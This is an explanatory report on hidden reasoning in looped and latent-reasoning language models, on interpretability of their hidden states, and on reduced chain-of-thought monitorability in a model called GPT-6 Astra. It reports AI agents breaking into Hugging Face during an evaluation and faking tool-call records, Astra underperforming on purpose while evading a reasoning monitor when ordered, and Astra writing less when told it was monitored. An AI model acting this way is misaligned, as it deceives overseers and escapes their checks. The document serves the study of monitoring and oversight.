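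Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, proposed that a system relies primarily on text if every path longer than 100,000 serial operations passes through a format made up mostly of words or pieces of words that at least some people can understand. He estimates that one forward pass of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, takes about 400 serial operations, so a model of that depth could loop about 250 times without exceeding the threshold.

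His threshold of 100,000 applies only to operations counted his way, which differ from Redwood's gates. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so his count works out to about four operations per layer, while Redwood's formula gives 86 for each layer of the 60-layer model. By his count, one pass of that model takes about 250 operations and four loops take 1,000. Latent feedback would cross the threshold after roughly 400 tokens. Measured in NLS depth instead, the model would reach 100,000 after 20 passes.

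Geoffrey Irving, also a safety researcher, argues that bounds of this kind offer little protection. Experts on circuit complexity told him that a depth limit is useful only if it is "very low", and he calls a limit in the hundreds a "fake bound". The essay's author takes him to mean hundreds of layers, since existing models already exceed a hundred operations. On that reading, even the 240 layers of the four-loop model with separate caches are too many to give much assurance.

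Theorems that tie hard problems to deep circuits support his caution. They describe how depth must grow with problem size, but they don't show that planning a particular act of sabotage takes more than 240 layers. Many long tasks also have shallow parallel solutions, as the pairwise updates show.

How much depth a model needs to cause harm may also depend on its surroundings. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation and faked records of their tool calls, the requests a model sends to other software. The essay's author had assumed that a rogue model would need to work out a complete plan in its hidden states, but after the incident thinks it may need only enough hidden reasoning to fake such records and so gain unmonitored time to think. The author guesses that twice the depth of GPT-4 would not be enough for a robust strategy of this kind, but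 that ten or twenty times might be.

Roger and Irving are answering different questions. Roger's threshold separates systems that work mainly through text from those that don't. It does this fairly well, since the designs in the table are far to one side or the other after 1,000 tokens, but Roger didn't promise that every system below the threshold is safe. Irving asks whether a bound can show that a system is safe, and nobody has shown that a bound of a few hundred layers can. A company can therefore use depth to show that it has kept the usual limit on hidden reasoning, but it still needs other evidence that the limit is low enough.

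### What developers could report

Outsiders can't calculate any of these figures for a secret architecture. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks AI companies to publish them, with outside verification. The reports would cover all general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public ones of six months earlier, including prototypes that a company uses only internally. Without such reports, a design that makes a model's reasoning unreadable could become well established before anyone outside the company knew about it.

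Companies would report each depth as a multiple of the depth of a known open model, calculated in the same way. This avoids most of the problems that arise when companies count different gates or put different amounts of effort into finding a shallow circuit. It also protects trade secrets, because the developer of the four-loop model could report four times the depth of an open 60-layer model without revealing whether it had used loops or more layers. Redwood Research suggests that the verifiers could rely on employee interviews and a whistleblower channel, without needing to see the architecture.

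Measuring depth alone would miss some hidden communication, such as agents reading parts of one another's caches, so Sheffield and colleagues also ask for a general description of how agents exchange information. Long-term memory needs similar attention because, if a model stores hidden vectors and reads them in later conversations, the path can run through all of those conversations. Under the proposal, companies would also disclose when they train a shallow model on the outputs of a deep one, because the shallow model might learn skills it could not have developed by itself, including ways of hiding messages in text.

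A single depth figure may not be enough for looped models. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the NLS paper, points out that a low depth may be a temporary setting that the company could easily raise. He wants to know how much better the model would perform with more loops, including after a little extra training. Sheffield and colleagues consider the greatest depth in actual use the most important number, but would also find it useful to know the greatest depth at which the model still works well.

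A report also has to state how much of the response it covers. If a company counted only the layers behind a single token, it would report 240 for both four-loop models, even though one of them has a hidden path of 180,240 layers by the time it answers.

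## Reading the hidden states directly

A high opaque depth would be less worrying if people could read the hidden states along the path. Interpretability researchers have tried this on looped models and on continuous thoughts. They can often recover individual numbers or words, but the reasoning that connects them is much harder to recover.

### Two lenses on Huginn

The simplest tool is the logit lens, which takes the model's usual conversion from top-layer state to token scores and applies it to a state from further down:

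$$z_i = \text{RMSNorm}(s_i)\, W_U$$

Here $s_i$ is the hidden state after layer $i$, RMSNorm rescales it to a standard size, $W_U$ is the model's output matrix, and $z_i$ holds a score for every token. If "6" scores highest at a layer halfway up the model, the hidden state there resembles one that would lead the model to write "6". The method works only if the middle layers represent information in roughly the same form as the top layer, and ordinary training doesn't require this.

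The coda lens first sends the state through Huginn's coda, the two layers that follow the last loop:

$$z_i = \text{RMSNorm}\big(C(\text{RMSNorm}(s_i))\big)\, W_U$$

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used both lenses to look for a hidden chain of thought in Huginn. They gave it 2,000 arithmetic questions with three one-digit numbers, such as "What is (9 + 8) * 2?", and told it to write only the answer. With 16 loops, or 68 executed layers, Huginn got 19% right.

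In an ordinary transformer, the logit lens tends to show a rough early guess that improves smoothly from layer to layer. Huginn's readings instead jumped back and forth within every loop. After the first layer of the recurrent block, the logit lens gave digits, while the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification". After the fourth and last layer, the logit lens gave words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens gave "6", "5" and "7" for the same state. Over 100 questions, nearly all of the coda lens's top five tokens after the fourth layer could begin a number, compared with almost none of the logit lens's.

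Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer is different because its output has to suit both the next loop and the coda. Later work by Blayney and colleagues, summarized in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026), is consistent with this. In the looped models they studied, each layer of the loop settles on its own fixed point, so the state keeps moving through the same cycle. Anyone reading these states therefore has to choose a lens for each layer, and the wrong one can make a state full of numbers look like nonsense.

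Lu and colleagues looked for separate steps by tracking how the tokens for the intermediate result and the answer ranked in each loop. For 2 * 3 + 1, these are 6 and 7. If the model works step by step, the 6 should rise in the ranking first and the 7 in a later loop. They used 67 questions that Huginn had answered correctly and whose two results were different single digits. Both tokens rose quickly in the first few loops, and the answer generally ranked above the intermediate result. On most questions the two swapped places around the sixth loop. This might mean that the model was revising its answer, but the researchers left that open.

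They find little evidence of a hidden chain of thought but don't rule one out. The test could easily have missed one. Each loop runs four layers, so both operations might fit into one or two loops and look simultaneous. The model also gets four out of five such questions wrong, so it may have guessed some of the 67 answers.

Their other experiment suggests there was not much to find. They tested Huginn on the GSM8K word problems without written reasoning and varied the number of loops:

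| Loops | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, % | 3.1 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.6 |

With written reasoning and 64 loops, Huginn scored 24.9%, or 38.1% when answers in any format counted. Extra loops evidently did not replace the written steps. The failed search for a hidden chain is therefore better evidence about Huginn's limited abilities than about whether such a chain would be readable in a stronger model.

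### Later probing of looped models

A more elaborate tool gives more encouraging results. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, measured how small changes to the state at one layer, $h_v$, affect the state at a later target layer, $h_t$, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_v = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_v}\right]$$

Multiplying a state by this matrix approximately translates it into the form the target layer uses. The output matrix then turns it into tokens. One prompt was about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". To answer, a model has to identify Italy, which isn't named in the prompt.

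In the larger of the two Ouro models, the lens recovered "Italy" when its target was the end of the same loop. With the model's final layer as the target, it showed only punctuation in the first three loops, even though meaningful content was present from the second loop on. Each loop seems to convert its results into a form close to output tokens, which the next loop converts back in a way that a single matrix can't capture.

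Ouro's training rewarded good predictions at the end of every loop, and its states are easiest to read at those points. The top token matched the model's final output in up to 92% of cases at the ends of the first three loops, but in only 71% one layer before the end of the last loop. For Huginn, whose training rewarded only the final output, the lens worked across no more than about two loops.

These findings match Lu and colleagues' result that what a reader finds depends heavily on the layer and the tool. But Wang and Reid did find an unwritten intermediate result. They also checked that such readings bear on behaviour by altering the states along directions the lens had identified, and the models' answers changed in the predicted way. In Ouro they had to repeat the change in every remaining loop, because each loop tended to restore the original content.

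That check matters because a state can contain information the model never uses. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) studied recurrent models that solve Sudokus, mazes and visual puzzles. Simple classifiers could read selected facts about a puzzle from the hidden states, but removing the directions the classifiers relied on did about as much damage as removing random directions.

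### Whether loops make a model easier to read

Some researchers think looped models could be unusually transparent. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, point out that Huginn was trained with random loop counts, so its coda had to learn to decode the state after any number of loops. Applying the coda after the ninth loop, for example, gives exactly what the model would output if it stopped there. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that the coda lens gives sensible readings after the fourth layer, where a loop ends.

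Cui and Ye recorded these readings over 30 loops on 260 multiple-choice questions. On a question about how starfish are classified, Huginn first spread its probability over all four options, then gave the most probability to "fish", then switched to the correct answer, "echinoderm". It switched in this way in 32% of cases. In 72% of those switches, the option it switched from was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. Huginn also took 54% more loops to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated.

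A monitoring system could log such readings alongside the text and concentrate on the tokens where they change. *LoopCD* (Yu, So and Park, 2026) applied the logit lens to Huginn's written solutions and found that the leading candidate usually pulled further ahead with each loop. For 10–15% of tokens, the model became confident early and then tried to revise its choice. These were often numbers, arithmetic operators or words such as "So" that begin a new step. Replacing such tokens at random made 53% of the correct GSM8K solutions wrong, compared with 31% for other tokens. A log of late revisions would therefore point to places that matter for the answer.

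But each reading is a guess at the next token. The shift from "fish" to "echinoderm" shows that the model changed its answer but not why, whereas a written chain of thought might explain that starfish have no backbone. Cui and Ye interpret the shift as search and error correction, but the readings would look much the same if the early loops gave a rough association and the later ones a better prediction. Accuracy was 34% higher in cases with a reversal than in cases without one, but these were different cases, and only 52% of the reversals ended at the correct answer.

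The model also passes its whole state to the next loop, including parts that don't affect the next token. Suppose a model is adding up a bill while working out whether anyone is checking its work. A lens that shows the model's best guess at the next digit could miss the second calculation.

### What continuous thoughts contain

Coconut and CODI learned from written solutions to reason in hidden vectors, so researchers can compare the vectors with the written steps they replaced. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B versions of both and applied the logit lens to these vectors. For a word problem involving three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each, the top tokens in Coconut's vectors included 30, then 40, then 70, which are the two products and their sum.

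They then searched automatically for complete solutions. They counted a solution as found if the numbers for all its steps appeared in a workable order among the ten most likely tokens at each thought. The search succeeded for 93% of the problems that the GPT-2 version of Coconut answered correctly, and for 65–71% with the other three models. For these figures, the search could take starting numbers from the question. When it could not, the rates fell to 65% for the GPT-2 version of Coconut and 8–17% for the others, whose thoughts contain mostly results. The best of five solutions taken from unrelated problems turned up only 2–8% of the time, so the matches are not just coincidences. However, the thoughts rarely contain a plus or times sign, so a reader has to work out the operations.

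This search requires a known solution, which a monitor would not have. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore built a second method that proposes a calculation for each decoded number and tests it by changing the question. If the 30 in the crossword problem comes from 10 times 3, changing 10 minutes to 11 should turn it into 33. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, the method found a full verified solution for 93% of correct answers when at least one of three such changes had to give the predicted number at each step, and for 67% when all three had to.

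The method succeeded up to 62 percentage points less often when the model's answer was wrong, which is when a reader would most want an explanation. Its success rate was also up to 49 points lower on the larger version of Coconut, though it hardly changed with size for CODI. Dilgren and Wiegreffe caution that the thoughts may be readable only because the models learned from written steps, and that the recovered solutions are plausible but not proven to be the ones the model used.

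Longer calculations are also harder to recover. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) tested CODI on chains of arithmetic operations. With three steps, both intermediate results appeared in the hidden vectors. With four or more, only the last one or two intermediate results could be decoded reliably, so a monitor would miss most of the earlier calculation.

### The dispute over parallel search

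Coconut's developers claimed that one continuous thought can hold several branches of a search at once. Their own comparison with pause tokens cast doubt on this, and a more direct test by Dilgren and Wiegreffe weakens the claim further. They forced models to answer the two sets of logic puzzles before producing any continuous thoughts, and the answers almost always stayed the same. They also trained models that could answer with or without thoughts after identical training, and Coconut's accuracy on these puzzles was the same in both modes. The model might still search when it uses its thoughts, or while it reads the question, but it doesn't need the thoughts for its high score.

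Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, compared three ways of obtaining continuous thoughts. Only models trained from scratch to reason with continuous thoughts showed signs of holding several options in one vector. In models that mixed token embeddings without training, and in existing language models fine-tuned to produce hidden thoughts (as Coconut was), the options collapsed into one or the model used a shortcut.

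The evidence for hidden search in Coconut is poor, but it seems possible in other designs. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) describes problems in which a model must follow links through a network, sometimes for eight steps or more. The researchers transplanted hidden states between pairs of problems whose links differed at a chosen distance from the start. If a model searches outward one step at a time, a nearby difference should affect the answer through early thoughts, and a distant one only through later thoughts. Only one of the three variants they tested strongly fitted this pattern. They interpret that variant's behavior as a "soft" forward search.

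### Whether interpretability can replace written reasoning

The most complete attempt to make hidden states readable concerns Google's DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model that revises each block of text for up to 48 rounds. Between rounds it passes on the draft and one extra vector per position. Each vector starts as a mixture of token embeddings like those in Soft Thinking. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated an upper bound on its opaque serial depth with and without counting the information passed between rounds as readable:

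| Model | Upper bound | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B, which writes token by token | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, readable between rounds | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, unreadable between rounds | 608,016 | 28.6 |

To decide which figure applies, the researchers removed the information that distinguished the less likely tokens in the mixtures from one another. DiffusionGemma matched its normal scores in coding, mathematics and science when the mixtures kept only tokens with a probability above 3%. Even in the first rounds, more than 85% of these tokens matched, or were similar in meaning to, words at or near the same position in the final text.

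This is stronger evidence than a successful reading with a lens, which doesn't show what else the state contains. Here the model did equally well without the rest of the state. The same test would suit Ouro, whose states at the ends of loops already resemble output tokens. If Ouro scored as well when each of those states was reduced to a few likely tokens, its loops would add much less opaque computation than one might expect from four loops.

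Existing monitoring tests gave similar results for DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4. Engels and colleagues note that this may partly be because long answers span many blocks, and each new block receives only the finished text of the earlier ones. Within a block, a necessary step can be missing from the finished text. They asked DiffusionGemma to continue a number sequence and to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In some runs it put the 3 in its draft, used it to calculate the next terms, and then replaced it with "Gold". A monitor would need the intermediate drafts to see that step.

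Researchers who studied DiffusionGemma believe it keeps most of the transparency of a written chain of thought, but they don't expect later models to do so automatically. Its vectors stay close to token embeddings because of how Google designed it. A different design, or heavy reinforcement learning on final answers, could make the vectors much harder to read.

Redwood Research considers this work worthwhile but thinks it unlikely that such tools can fully replace a chain of thought. It predicts that they will become less effective as models grow, but offers no experiment to support this. Fewer solutions were readable in the larger version of Coconut than in the small one, which fits the prediction, but the results for CODI stayed steady. Both models are tiny by current standards.

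The two groups disagree most clearly about whether successfully reading the hidden states should lower a model's opaque depth. Engels and colleagues think it should, which reduces DiffusionGemma's opaque depth from 28.6 times that of Gemma 4 to 1.1 times, and they want developers to repeat such tests on new models. Under Redwood's rules, DiffusionGemma's vectors still count as unreadable, whatever such tests find. That seems too strict for DiffusionGemma as it is now, but Redwood wants a figure available before training, when there are no hidden states to test.

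## GPT-6 Astra and tests of reasoning without text

Outsiders can't apply any of these tools to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, because they have neither its weights nor a description of its architecture. Test results suggest that Astra can do much more than earlier OpenAI models without writing its reasoning down, but researchers disagree about whether its architecture is the reason.

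### A reported design and a statement about depth

On September 1, 2026, the technology news outlet The Information reported that Astra has a looped design. The next day, an episode of the outlet's daily show, *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026), called it a "new looping reasoning architecture". According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, the original article compared the design to Geiping and colleagues' Huginn and reported that OpenAI limits its use to keep the chain of thought legible.

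Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the report, if accurate, might be the worst news for AI safety so far (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). "Neuralese" is an informal name for reasoning in hidden vectors. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that "the depth of the computation graph" of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4".

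His statement neither confirms nor denies looping. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…*, writes that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited how far it used the looped architecture. That comes close to confirming it. A week later, Raschka still described the architecture as rumoured.

Kahn also describes looped models as producing no readable text except the final answer. A looped model can still write out its reasoning, and OpenAI has published samples of Astra's written reasoning.

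OpenAI has not published how many layers or loops Astra has, or whether the loops share a key-value cache. Kahn reports that Pachocki promised more details of the architecture, but none seem to have appeared by early October. OpenAI revised Astra's system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, several times up to September 29, but none of the listed changes concern the architecture.

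### What "within a factor of two" leaves open

OpenAI has never said how many layers GPT-4 has. If it had 120, to pick a number for illustration, the 60-layer models with four loops compared earlier would be just within a factor of two of it, at 240 layers per token. Both would fit Pachocki's statement if he was counting the layers behind a single token, but over 1,000 tokens the model with a shared cache has a hidden path of about 180,000 layers.

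Pachocki did not say which count he meant. Two other OpenAI researchers, Tomek Korbak and Micah Carroll, publicly denied that the company had trained a recurrent or "neuralese" model. Because those terms are loose, the denials do not rule out every form of cache sharing, but they would be seriously misleading if Astra's hidden path grew longer with every token.

Pachocki's statement uses GPT-4 as the point of comparison, but Redwood Research considers it plausible that OpenAI's best models before Astra were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat less deep. Astra could then be two or three times as deep as those models and still fit his statement. The essay on Astra includes a guess that the model has three or four loops, but the guess is based on his statement and not on inside information.

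### Monitors learn less from Astra's reasoning

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists a decline in monitorability among the most important facts about the launch. The evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the main set of tests, the model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what it did. In some tests, the task includes a hint, and the question is whether the hint influenced the model's answer. Others use mathematics problems with only a few possible routes to the solution, and the question is which steps the model took. In the rest, the question is about a property of the output that a grader can check, such as whether a program cheats to pass its tests.

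The score is the share of real cases a monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly clears, so a monitor must do both well to score high. A monitor that catches 80% of the real cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72. OpenAI ran each test with monitors that saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and final output, or everything.

Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of reasoning. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter chains of thought, more of which are empty or nearly empty. When it compared chains of similar length, the gap largely closed for longer reasoning in several tests, but remained in a test about destructive actions and in one about health questions. There, the added information changed Astra's answers, but the explanation in its reasoning seemed unrelated to that information.

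Monitors that saw only actions and outputs did better with Astra, partly because its final answers mentioned the hint more often. Monitors that saw everything still did worse with Astra at most lengths. OpenAI concludes that Astra has less need to put its reasoning into words and less of a tendency to do so. Korbak and colleagues distinguished these two reasons for written reasoning, and both seem to have weakened in a single model generation.

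### Control over the written reasoning

A model that can control what its chain of thought looks like could also keep things out of it. OpenAI measured this control with CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks that each pair a problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. It reported results for three question-answering benchmarks. Longer chains are harder to control, so the fairest comparison is between chains of similar length. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1%, and the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%.

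The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran its own version. It also measured how long a problem each model could solve without written reasoning. The table shows these results alongside two from OpenAI:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed an instruction about its reasoning, 750–1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed an instruction about its reasoning (UK AISI) | 48% | 93% |
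| Longest mathematics problems solved half the time without written reasoning (UK AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate wrong answers that a monitor of the reasoning caught, after an order to avoid detection (OpenAI) | nearly 100% | under 11% |

In the last test, OpenAI told both models to underperform on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous capabilities. Both lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, the monitor still detected almost every case with Sol but few with Astra. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring system, even when given the whole record, caught almost none of the wrong answers from either model. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably detect a model that chose to underperform.

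Astra did this under orders, which doesn't show that it would do so unprompted. In another test, though, its behaviour changed somewhat without such an order. OpenAI had Astra attack a decoy system. When nobody mentioned a monitor, one that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI told Astra that such a monitor was present, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught considerably fewer. A monitor that also had access to the actions still caught them all.

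### No sign of a hidden code

OpenAI also looked for steganography, which means hiding a message inside ordinary-looking text. It gave Astra a software task and a secret mathematics problem to solve at the same time. Astra normally needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve these problems, so they were too hard to do without writing. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor checking the full record for irrelevant mathematics detected it every time. OpenAI says it has seen no evidence that Astra can hide necessary reasoning in unrelated text.

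This result matters beyond secret codes because it is the best public evidence that Astra does not carry long calculations from token to token in hidden form. Astra writes thousands of tokens while it works on software, and a model with a usable hidden path between tokens could do the mathematics along that path at the same time. Astra evidently couldn't, or at least didn't, and had to write the mathematics out. The test doesn't rule out a link between tokens that training never taught Astra to use.

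The test does not fully support OpenAI's inference that evading its monitors may be largely limited to tasks that need no chain of thought. The mathematics problems were irrelevant to the software task, so any written work on them looked suspicious. In a harmful task, many of the difficult steps may look like normal work. A model could write those steps down and leave out only its reason for taking them, which it might need very little computation to work out.

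### Answering without written reasoning

The most direct way to measure how much a model can do without text is to make it answer immediately. OpenAI found that Astra could do a much wider range of tasks this way than earlier OpenAI models. Some of these tasks required an immediate numerical answer, so the model could not move its reasoning into the reply or into calls to other software. OpenAI does not plan to offer customers a setting that turns reasoning off.

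UK AISI measured Astra's ability to reason without text as a time horizon, which is how long a person would need to solve problems that the model solves half the time. On competition mathematics, Astra's horizon without written reasoning was 30.9 minutes. UK AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems during training, which would inflate the figure. The institute had limited time for its tests, did not check whether Astra can evade monitors in practice, and makes no claim about its overall monitorability.

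The estimate cited earlier from the essay on Astra, that 1.3 times as many layers go with a doubling of the horizon, comes from a study by Gould, Ward and colleagues (2026). Applied to the increase from Sol to Astra, it gives

$$\frac{30.9}{3.6} \approx 8.6 \approx 2^{3.1}, \qquad 1.3^{3.1} \approx 2.3$$

An increase of that size would correspond to about 2.3 times as many layers, within the two- to threefold increase that Redwood Research considers possible. This agreement is suggestive, but it is weak evidence. The figure of 1.3 is uncertain, probably in part because models with more layers also tend to be larger and better trained. If loops help less than new layers, looping might have to multiply depth by more than 2.3 to have the same effect. Better training would also raise the horizon at a fixed depth, and contamination would make the real increase smaller than 8.6.

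The calculation shows only that a modest increase in depth could produce a large jump in results on this test. We can't use it to infer Astra's depth from its result.

### LatentMathBench

Competition problems differ in how many dependent steps they need, and a clever solver may find a shortcut. LatentMathBench, a public benchmark by an independent developer, generates calculations with a known number of steps. The original version gives starting values for four variables, such as a = 8, b = 9, c = 2 and d = 3, and then a long list of instructions. For example, after "b = b - d", "d = a + 1" and "b = b - c", b is 4 and d is 9. The list ends with a question about one variable, and the model has to reply with just the number. The developer checked that the models had used no reasoning tokens.

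The horizon here is the number of steps at which a model gets half the answers right. Astra's horizon was about four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and about seven times that of GPT-4.

The developer then noticed that Astra could sometimes predict the result of a long calculation without doing every step. Multiplication and division make this easier because they can give the same result for different earlier values. For example, if the last step divides a small number by a much larger one and rounds down, the result is 0 whatever happened before. Two new versions of the test avoid these operations. One uses only swaps, and the other uses addition, subtraction and bitwise exclusive or. All the models scored lower on them, but Astra's horizon was still about three times that of the others.

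A model can have three times the horizon of another without having three times the depth. If a model carries out one instruction per layer, three times as many steps need three times as many layers. But swaps can be combined in pairs, as in the earlier example of counting 1s, and a model that does this needs only $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ more rounds to handle three times as many swaps. The version with addition and exclusive or probably leaves less room for such combinations, which makes it a better test of serial work. Even on that version, Astra may do more with each layer rather than use more layers.

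If Astra is at most twice as deep per token as GPT-4, depth alone is unlikely to explain why it managed seven times as many steps. Training must also matter, since Sol managed nearly twice as many steps as GPT-4 and nobody has reported that Sol has loops. The developer tested only OpenAI models because Anthropic's service blocked the requests, so we don't know whether another company's ordinary transformer would do equally well.

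### Why the scores don't point to a shared cache

The developer designed LatentMathBench to test a suspicion that Astra's early loops can read what late loops computed for previous tokens. If they can, Astra could update the variables as it moves through the list, and its hidden calculation would get longer with every instruction. A score well beyond what its depth per token allows might then reveal that access.

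However, the instructions are all in the prompt, and servers normally process prompts in parallel. A shared cache lengthens the hidden path only while the model generates text, and in this test the model generates little more than one number. A server that processes a long prompt in chunks could add one crossing per chunk, still far fewer than one per instruction. The same applies to UK AISI's test.

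A shared cache is therefore a poor explanation for Astra's scores on either test, even if Astra has one. Latent feedback would also help little on these tests, because existing models that have it don't use it while processing the prompt unless the user runs the prompt again. A test can detect a shared cache or latent feedback only if it lets the model write many tokens before answering. OpenAI's secret mathematics problems allowed this, and Astra did not solve them silently.

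### Capability, depth or both

OpenAI's researchers attribute the drop in monitorability mainly to a more capable model. Pachocki thinks chain-of-thought monitoring is getting weaker for reasons that do not depend on architecture. He has since cited training in more complex environments, models better at manipulating their own reasoning, and pretraining improvements that make models smarter even without written reasoning. Korbak has also said he does not think architectural changes caused the drop.

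OpenAI makes a narrower claim in the system card. It is "quite confident" that Astra's architecture does not explain the model's greater control over its chain of thought, and "fairly confident" that it did not train the model to have this control by directly grading its reasoning. OpenAI found that control increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. The architecture presumably stayed the same during that stage, so something in the training must have caused the increase.

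The trend across models supports OpenAI here. On chains of similar length, control had already risen from 1.7% to 16.1% between GPT-5.5 and Sol. The odds (successes divided by failures) rose elevenfold in that step and eightfold from Sol to Astra. If looping is new in Astra, it can't explain the earlier rise, and the later rise isn't unusually large.

But OpenAI gives no similar assurance in the card about how well Astra works without a chain of thought, where more depth would be expected to help. OpenAI also found that the two abilities are correlated across its models. This makes sense, because a model that doesn't need the text to solve a problem can write whatever it is told to. In one published example, OpenAI asked a trivia question and told the models not to reason about it. Astra described a sunlit desk and still gave the right answer. If extra depth lets a model solve more problems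 without writing out its reasoning, it could also give the model more control over its text, even if that control develops in training.

Redwood Research says the cause is unclear but considers the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. The evidence is also consistent with better training alone, since a better-trained model of the same depth would also write less, follow more instructions about its reasoning and solve longer problems without writing out the steps. The most likely explanation is that training accounts for most of the increase in control, while training and depth both contributed, in unknown proportions, to the work Astra can do silently.

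OpenAI could separate the two by running Astra with fewer loops, if it has loops, and repeating the tests. If its horizon without written reasoning dropped sharply, that would suggest that depth matters, although the model might also do badly because it never trained with so few loops. Training two smaller models that differ only in depth would be a cleaner test. OpenAI expresses confidence about the architecture's role, so it may have done something like this, but it has not published how it reached that view.

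### Whether the loop count is a dial

Greenblatt welcomed Pachocki's statement but pointed out that it is compatible with Astra's depth being a "dial" that OpenAI has set low for now. He asked whether OpenAI could easily turn it up, and whether Astra's ability to reason without text had jumped above the trend. UK AISI's result suggests that it has, unless contamination caused most of the increase.

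Research models show that the number of loops can be changed after training, but not always with good results. Huginn was trained with random loop counts and gives sensible results over a wide range of them, while Ouro was trained mostly with four loops and gets worse beyond that. Whether Astra's loop count can be usefully changed therefore depends on how OpenAI trained it, which the published accounts don't reveal.

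The essay argues that there is no reason to worry more about a looped model than about an ordinary model of equal depth. A 32-layer model that runs twice should be no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that runs once, and might be slightly easier because its repeated layers are less flexible. The essay still treats looped models as the greater concern because they could lead to deeper models. A company could do nearly all the training at a low loop count and raise the count afterwards, whereas it would have to pay for an ordinary model's extra layers throughout pretraining.

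Greenblatt's last question was whether Astra's design makes it natural to increase depth greatly in future models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in reply to Pachocki that other companies might do this even if OpenAI chooses not to, and asked him to help set an industry standard with technical specifications. OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models behave well outside their training. It has not said what the limit is or whether it applies to the number of loops.
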